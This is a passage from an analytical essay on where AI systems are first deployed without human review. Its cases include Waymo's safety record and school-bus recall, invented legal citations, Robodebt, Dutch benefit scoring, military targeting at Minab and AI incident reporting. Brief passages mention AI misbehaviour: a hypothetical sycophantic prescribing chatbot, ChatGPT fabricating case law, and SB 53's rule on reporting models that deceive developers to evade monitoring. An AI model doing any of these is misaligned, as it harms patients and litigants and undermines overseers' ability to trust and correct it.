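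In October, Utah added three pilots covering first prescriptions for acne, further refills, and care plans for pelvic-floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, costs from $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). All three pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). Two large health systems have signed on to the wider programme (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026), and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

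### From driver assistance to driverless taxis

Forecasts of driverless cars were far too optimistic about timing. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. In October 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operated in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

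Engineers grade driving automation by how much the driver has to do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, explains the grades in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver can look away but has to take over when the car signals. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions.

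Tesla introduced its Level 2 system, Autopilot, in 2015, and such systems are now widely available. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. If removing the human were a gradual process, Level 3 cars should have come in between, but they are still very rare. Google had found one reason in 2013, when employees testing its highway system stopped paying attention and at least one fell asleep. The company gave up on supervised driving and aimed for cars that needed no driver. The IIHS also warns that monotony tires people who supervise Level 2 systems and that many trust the technology too much. If people stop checking as a system improves, human supervision is a poor intermediate step toward full automation.

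Supervised and driverless systems moved onto freeways and city streets in opposite orders. Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise began mainly on freeways, which have no crossings and few pedestrians. Waymo began on city streets and carried its first public passengers on freeways only in November 2025. A car that can't interpret a situation can usually stop on a city street, but stopping on a freeway may cause a fatal crash. Developers therefore seem to have chosen roads by technical difficulty while a driver was there to catch mistakes, and to have given more weight to the harm an error could cause once the driver was gone.

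Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Freight is a partial exception to this order. Aurora began driverless truck runs on a Texas freeway in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

Driverless cars also still need human help sometimes. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for help from a remote worker 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. This catches mistakes only when the software detects a difficulty, so it misses those the software makes confidently.

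### How Waymo's crash record compares with human driving

Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. By September 2026 they had reached about 357,000 in California alone. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and the company publishes their crash rates beside estimates for human drivers. The IIHS separately compared the two using about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rates it found.

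| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's analysis) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury (Waymo's analysis) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle (Waymo's analysis) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Comparing Waymo fairly with human drivers requires several adjustments. Waymo has to report even minor contact, while people often don't report crashes. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which are harder to overlook. It takes human crash rates from police records in the same cities, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that increase, the human rate would be about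 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The IIHS reviewed 736 public-road crashes reported by several companies and judged from the descriptions that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos. The IIHS estimated that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The crash reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

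The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautions that Waymo did not use freeways during the study period and that its cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars had no rider for 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter of 2026. But Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which empty seats would not explain. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the results may not hold on a snowy mountain pass.

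The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would set. Deaths are still too rare to compare well, even at this mileage. But the company's records and the independent study agree closely on injuries, and uncertainty about freeways or snow does not change that result for city streets.

The IIHS's strongest criticism is of the monitoring system. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. Crash counts alone can be misleading. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

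### Faults that appeared only at scale

Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that mileage, a fault that occurs once per million miles would appear about 50 times a quarter. In a test fleet driving 100,000 miles a quarter, it would appear about once every two and a half years. Cars that run the same software can also repeat the same mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software incorrectly predicted how the truck, which was being towed at an odd angle, would move.

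Other faults occur only in a large fleet, so testing a single car can't reveal them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos at dark traffic lights sent requests for remote workers to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Each request was reasonable, but there were too many for the workers to handle, and stationary cars blocked streets.

Emergency scenes exposed weaknesses in both driver-assistance systems and driverless cars. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had hit vehicles or barriers at emergency scenes. Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023 and added stronger reminders for drivers to pay attention. Crashes continued, so NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. By August 2023, San Francisco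 firefighters had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless taxis getting in their way.

School buses provide the best-documented case. American drivers generally have to stop, and stay stopped, while a school bus has its red lights flashing. In NHTSA's recall document, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes stopped and then drove on. The software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which caused no such trouble until an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes wrongly classified a car as blocking the bus, and the car moved to get out of the way.

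The first known case of a Waymo passing a school bus was on 22 September 2025. An Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo doing this that month, and NHTSA opened an investigation a month later, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while examining a rise in such events, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. The update made the software prioritize staying still for a school bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December, by which time it had counted 12 citations and no collisions.

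Using cameras on its buses, Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus passing violations by Waymo cars by late November 2025, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, which Topka (2025) sent to Waymo on the regulator's behalf. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of these came after Waymo assured the district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update. But the violations continued after the recall, and Austin's count had reached 23 by the time federal accident investigators opened a case in January 2026, according to Education Week (2026).

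In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate for 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many violations went unrecorded in districts without bus cameras.

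Before the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A comparison with human error helped bring AI into breast screening, but NHTSA is asking whether the defect is fixed, not whether Waymos break this rule less often than people do. Regulators may therefore require a lower error rate than the break-even formula gives.

### What decided the order

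Within each sector, unattended use of AI mostly began where errors were easier to tolerate. Medicine started with eye tests that patients can repeat and doses that a sensor can monitor, and Utah's scheme excludes several riskier kinds of drug. Waymo started on quiet streets, then moved to busy cities and later to freeways. Reviewed use followed a different order, with mammogram software arriving before AI scribes because pattern-matching on images became possible first and Medicare paid for it.

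Error tolerance poorly explains the difference in AI deployment between driving and medicine. Driverless taxis carry passengers in 15 metropolitan areas, while AI that prescribes acne treatment is a pilot in one state, even though a driving error can kill someone in a second. Law explains much of the difference. A company can put a driverless car on American roads without prior federal approval if the vehicle meets equipment standards, and several states grant permits for driverless service. Prescribing laws barred software altogether until Utah waived them.

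Technical difficulty, by contrast, delayed driving more than medicine. Google began its driving project in 2009 and took eleven years to open a public service, whereas a chatbot that could handle a routine refill was available as soon as Utah allowed one. The savings also differ, since a driverless taxi company saves a driver's wages on every trip, while renewing a prescription takes a doctor little time.

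Driving errors are also easier than medical errors to count and to attribute to a company. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and its owner, General Motors, ended the taxi business a year later. A patient who reacts badly to a renewed drug may blame the drug, the illness or old age, so the company that automated the renewal might never hear about the reaction.

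### Plain errors and wrong priorities

Most of the known failures in both sectors are plain errors. The mammogram software did not recognise cancers well enough to help, Whisper produced words that nobody had spoken, and the Waymos misjudged a towed truck. Cruise's software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which pulling over would have been sensible, and the car dragged the pedestrian as it pulled over.

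The school-bus fault is closer to misalignment. The cars could detect the buses and had often stopped correctly. In the failures, a prediction error triggered a goal that the developers had added for good reasons, and the software ranked that goal above a more important one. Better vision would not have fixed the ranking. The fault became visible because failing to stop for a school bus looks odd and happens in public, where people are likely to film it.

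Some faults fit neither category. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its driving software could roll slowly through stop signs. The developers had intended this behavior, but it was illegal, so the regulator's conflict was with the company's own decision.

Few clear cases of misalignment have come from medicine. One likely reason is that most approved devices only classify images, which gives them little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal. A prescribing chatbot has more opportunity because it talks to patients, who usually want the drug. If sycophancy made it too willing to believe a patient who reported no side effects, the patient would have no reason to complain. Doctors can catch this error while they review every order. Once they stop, someone would have to compare renewals with patients' later outcomes to find it.

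## Early use where errors are costly: courts, public benefits and war

Doctors and driverless-taxi companies mostly let AI act alone first where its mistakes were easier to tolerate, but lawyers, welfare agencies and armed forces seem to have adopted automated systems early for work in which a mistake can make someone lose a lawsuit, a home or their life. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of steamboats and meatpacking suggest this may be because the people who chose these systems expected others to bear the harm from mistakes.

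### Invented cases in court

In March 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. They had used ChatGPT for research, and at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court they could not find those decisions. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin, the two lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had kept defending the cases instead of correcting the record.

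With a few exceptions, the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 719 cases around the start of 2026 (Social Science Space, 2026) and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

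New cases may have become less common. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models. But court decisions can take months to reach the database, so recent counts may be incomplete. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 944 cases date from before 2026, and Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them after the year began. If the third-quarter count grew in the same proportion, it would reach about 490 and the decline would disappear.

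Far more lawyers use AI than appear in these cases. Hicks cites one survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work, and another in which 96% of law firms' summer associates did, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Nobody knows how many invented citations the courts have missed.

### Why courts find these errors

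Several features of court cases raise the share of AI failures that people notice, trace to AI and report. The opposing side gains by discrediting a filing. An invented case is easy to expose because a real one has a citation that anyone can look up. People seldom doubt that a fake case came from AI, because lawyers rarely made up whole decisions before chatbots. The judge also usually writes a public decision.

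Scientific papers also contain invented references, but there is no opposing lawyer to check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to works that did not exist. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. A reader can look up a paper as easily as a court case, so these errors probably escape notice more often because readers have less reason to check, partly because an invented reference usually does less harm in a paper than in a legal brief.

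Courts are worse at finding mistakes that are subtler than invented citations. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer learned that his filing contained nonexistent quotations from real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to concede. A lawyer who knows the client might notice, but the opponent has no reason to complain. Fewer invented citations would therefore not show that AI's legal work had become sound.

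### What the errors cost the lawyer

Lawyers' use of AI is compatible with Brooks's version of the adoption claim, because a lawyer is supposed to check everything before filing it. Some don't, and a low expected penalty may explain why. Suppose that checking the citations in a brief costs a lawyer $200 in time, one unchecked brief in 100 contains an invented case, and the court catches half of these. If being caught costs $10,000, skipping the check costs the lawyer $50 on average, which is less than the cost of checking. If being caught costs $50,000, the average loss rises to $250 and checking becomes worthwhile.

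Penalties vary widely. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). In a bankruptcy dispute, a federal appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care, though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*). A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Payments like that shift some of the burden back to the person who caused it. When penalties are milder, much of the burden stays with the opponent and the court, who spend time looking for decisions that do not exist.

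AI use by people who represent themselves in court needs a different explanation. They often bear the full loss from a bad filing, but many cannot afford a lawyer and would otherwise do their own research unaided. A chatbot that sometimes invents cases may still look better than doing so. In the break-even formula, both the saving and the incumbent error rate, here that of unaided research, are high.

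### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used simple averaging, not machine learning. From 2016 a program divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. For example, a student might have no income for half the year, correctly claim benefits, and then earn A$26,000 in a job. The program would spread the wages over the whole year, calculate that the student had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and send a demand for repayment. The student then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

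Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, and the automated scheme could start about that many inquiries in a week. A person checking a case might have asked when the student had worked, but the program applied the same false assumption to everyone.

The government had reason to know of the problem from the outset, because its own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not establish a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An appeal would have moved the case to a level where decisions were public, but the government did not appeal. It conceded only in November 2019, in a federal court case. By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people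 and collected about A$751 million.

Machine learning was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that having a foreign nationality could raise the score, and that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores. The model selected families for scrutiny, and officials then applied the law so strictly that parents could have to repay a whole year's benefits over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A fraud team also stopped payments to groups of parents because they had used the same childcare agency.

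Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some lost their homes. The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents in 2017, but the data protection authority did not rule until 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021. Parents could see a demand for money but not the score that had led to it, so even those who knew they had done nothing wrong could not have traced the demand to the model.

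These errors stayed hidden much longer than those in *Mata v. Avianca*, partly because the people affected lacked the means to look for them. An airline can pay lawyers to check a brief, but a welfare recipient who gets a demand for A$2,000 may assume the government is right, and a lawyer would cost more than the debt. Each recipient also sees only their own case, and the agency, which could see the pattern across cases, has little reason to look for it.

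### A current dispute over insurance

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients brought a class action in Minnesota against the American health insurer UnitedHealth. They say the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for nursing homes too early. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Their complaint alleges that nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

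UnitedHealth replies that medical directors, not the tool, make coverage decisions, following Medicare rules and the terms of the patient's plan. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's predictions. If that is right, people made the final decisions but had little freedom to correct the tool.

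The figure of nine in ten covers only the refusals that patients appealed, so it is not the error rate for all refusals. If there were 100,000 refusals, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Those who appealed may have had the strongest cases, so the share of wrong refusals among the other 99,800 could be far lower. It could also be high, but no one could tell from appeals alone.

The way companies are paid can reward such errors. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, and earn a share of the money saved when treatment does not go ahead. Medicare defends the trial by saying that a licensed clinician must make every refusal and that it can penalise companies for wrongful ones. Those safeguards matter because a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges earns the company as much as a correct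 one.

### The Maven system in Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals for American forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike. In principle, a person therefore reviews the AI's output before a strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the system condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

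The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With help from the Maven system, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab was one of the sites hit that day. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to a reconstruction by AP (2026). Iranian officials put the toll above 175. The school stood inside the walled compound of a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it, but the Guard had fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier.

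### Software, old intelligence and human decisions

Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who developed targets did not know. A former employee said the Pentagon's lists of protected sites were also known to be out of date, and that work on updating them stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

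The role of software in the strike is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary military assessment that the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It also reports officials' view that the strike was a human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that a later internal review blamed old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. These accounts need not conflict. Old maps could have caused an error in the software's output, and people could still have relied on that output too much.

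Human review was a poor safeguard here because the reviewers relied on the same information. Semafor notes that people with outdated records had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked to compare them with older ones.

Speed probably made matters worse. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many teams can work at once and some planning must have happened earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what they receive. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, warned that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions.

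President Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible. The White House says the United States does not target civilians. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

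The Pentagon had still not published any findings by 26 November. In May an American commander told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold back the report until after the 3 November elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility within a month.

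People worldwide know about the deaths in Minab, but only the Pentagon and its suppliers can see what the software displayed and who relied on it. Outsiders therefore cannot yet say whether the AI system caused the failure. The public evidence suggests an ordinary error, with no sign that the software pursued an aim its users had not given it.

### Whose tolerance counts

| System | Who chose it | Who bore most of the harm | Time until a court or public authority acknowledged the error |
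|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca* | Two lawyers | Their client, the airline and the court | Under four months from filing |
| Robodebt | Australian government | Benefit recipients | Over three years from launch |
| Dutch risk model | Dutch tax authority | Parents | About seven years from first use |
| Maven, if it contributed at Minab | US military | Children, parents and school staff | No published findings after almost nine months |

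In all four cases, people other than the deployer bore most of the harm. The break-even formula can include this. If the deployer bears only a share s of each loss, unattended use pays for the deployer when:

p < h + B/(sL)

With the hospital's figures from earlier, the limit is 0.12% if the hospital bears the whole loss, 0.3% if it bears a tenth and 2.1% if it bears a hundredth. Until the refunds began, the agency running Robodebt even gained money when someone paid a false debt, so a less accurate program could look more successful in the budget.

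The Australian government eventually repaid the money, cancelled the remaining unlawful debts and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The government as a whole therefore had little tolerance for these errors, but the ministers and officials who ran the scheme could tolerate them because most of the costs came after they had left those roles. An account based on the deployer's tolerance has to specify who in an organisation decides and how far ahead they look.

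### Urgency, competition and trust in review

Urgency can lead armed forces to adopt automation early and let it act unattended, even when errors kill their own people. Since around 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a human order for each shot. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. Armed forces accept such risks because a person is often too slow to stop a missile. In those cases, relying on a person would fail close to 100% of the time, so automation can make terrible mistakes and still be the better choice. Urgency is a weaker explanation for Minab, where the school had stood in the same place for years, although commanders wanted to strike many targets before Iran could respond.

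Competition also encourages early use. Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy a month before the war, and the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, praised tools that let leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. A law firm whose rivals research more cheaply faces similar but milder pressure. In both cases, the benefit of AI includes not falling behind, which could justify early use even by a deployer who bore every loss.

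Deployers may instead have trusted human review to catch the errors and never meant to tolerate them. Lawyers are supposed to read their citations, Dutch officials examined the high-scoring applications, and an American officer orders each strike. The best way to tell misplaced trust from tolerance is to see what deployers do once they learn that review has failed. Australia kept averaging incomes for more than two years after the tribunal's rulings, which is hard to explain as misplaced trust. According to Hudson, the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March, while it was still investigating Minab. That is weaker evidence of tolerance, since officials may sincerely have believed that the software was not to blame.

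Defenders of AI targeting can also argue that people did worse without it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and the Kabul strike. These cases show that people made grave errors without AI, but not how often. No public source gives an error rate per strike with or without Maven. Even a lower error rate might not save lives if the number of strikes rises. If planners working by hand hit the wrong target once in 500 strikes and make 100 strikes a day, they make one such error every five days. A system that makes half as many errors per strike but allows 1,000 strikes a day makes one every day. The break-even formula doesn't account for this because it holds the number of tasks fixed.

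### Whether the revised forecast can fail

The revised forecast is that AI is used early where the people who deploy it suffer little from its errors. Like the original claim, it can fit any outcome if its defenders decide afterwards who suffered. The Dutch government's resignation, for example, could count as evidence that the deployers had a lot to lose or only a little, depending on whether one looks at what ministers eventually lost or what officials expected to lose in 2013.

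These cases are also a biased sample, because they are well known for having gone badly wrong. They leave out agencies that could have passed errors on to the public but chose not to automate, and agencies that automated without much harm. A fair test would start with a list of possible uses and record, before anyone adopted them, who would be liable, how easily victims could appeal and whether the deployer would profit from an error.

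If AI is used first where errors harm people other than the deployer, welfare agencies would automate the search for overpayments earlier than the search for underpayments, even though both use the same records, because errors in the first search cost claimants money and errors in the second cost the agency money. Lawyers would also check AI's citations more often in courts that start to impose heavy penalties than in similar courts that don't. It would count against this forecast if the underpayment searches came first or if heavier penalties made no difference. The forecast already fits missile defence poorly, because the deployer automated early there despite being harmed by many of the errors.

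## Incident reports: what went wrong in deployed systems

Lawyers, tribunals and journalists exposed the failures in courts, welfare and war, usually after someone had suffered a serious loss. Most everyday uses of AI have no opposing lawyer to check the output or tribunal to hear complaints. The public learns about failures in coding, chat and customer service mostly from news reports, which two large databases collect. Governments also require companies to report some failures, but mainly in fields such as transport and medicine, where errors can do serious harm.

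### What gets into the databases

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other public document about harm involving AI, and its editors decide whether the document describes a new incident. The database contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), and the numbering on the database's website had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that just 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

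The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates this work with its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 clusters of news articles a day to find incidents, in which AI has led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but its criteria for inclusion are much looser. Within two days that month, it listed Norway's limits on data centres, a forecast of job losses in Germany and Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes. It also collects articles about an event for only four days, so news of a later lawsuit is likely to appear as a separate event.

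*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets stricter rules. An entry must describe a specific event in which AI contributed to harm or nearly did. Mistakes that stay in testing or in a private draft usually don't count, and neither does a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on. It is a near miss if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

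These rules make sense for a record of harm, but they exclude most failures that do no harm because the application tolerates errors. A programmer whose tests catch a bug, for example, has no incident to report. So a small number of entries about drafting or coding doesn't show that AI rarely fails at them.

### What companies have to report

In the United States, the most detailed reporting duties apply to vehicles. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, named companies must report certain crashes if a driverless system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets a five-day deadline for reporting a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Companies with driverless cars must also submit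 monthly reports on many crashes that only damage property.

Even these rules leave gaps. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact, and it declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. Waymo's cars could drive past stopped school buses without triggering a crash report if they hit nobody. Companies whose cars send back detailed data learn of more crashes than companies that rely on owners to tell them, so they report more. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

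For medical devices, the FDA keeps a database of reported injuries and malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on about 950 AI devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety. StarFish Medical, a company that designs medical devices, points out that most of the reports concerned only two devices, and that a single wrong result may not look like a malfunction. Suppose a manufacturer promises that its software finds 85% of cancers, but it finds only 75%. A clinic that sees 20 cancers a year would have five misses instead of three, and could easily put the difference down to chance.

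An incident report doesn't establish what caused an injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes two patients who had strokes and blamed the AI in a surgical navigation system called TruDi. The company that now owns TruDi says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

Laws written specifically for AI cover few everyday failures. The European Union's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models and, once the relevant rules apply, high-risk systems. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that no authority has to combine or publish these reports. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The incidents that large developers must report within 15 days include catastrophes and losses of control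 that cause death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Very few other laws require anyone to report misalignment itself. The law exempts these SB 53 reports from public-records requests, according to Sidley Austin, and McGuireWoods (2025) says the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

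None of these laws requires a shop to report a chatbot that misstates its refund policy, or a software company to report an agent that deletes a customer's files. The uses where people tolerate the most errors therefore have the fewest reporting duties. Their failures become public when someone posts about them, sues or talks to a journalist.

### Why more reports need not mean more failures

News coverage skews incident counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media reports over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The counts also depend on what editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in the three months to January, according to Atherton's earlier roundup. But some of the later incidents were added because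 Atherton noticed faked election videos in Kosovo and then searched back through the local news. The later batch also includes 18 incidents involving cars, robots and other physical systems and 11 involving AI agents, but these counts don't show which kind of system is more dangerous.

News coverage per fatal aircraft accident increased between 1996 and 2017, even though such accidents became rarer, according to a study cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that declining coverage is the larger problem for AI, because journalists lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine.

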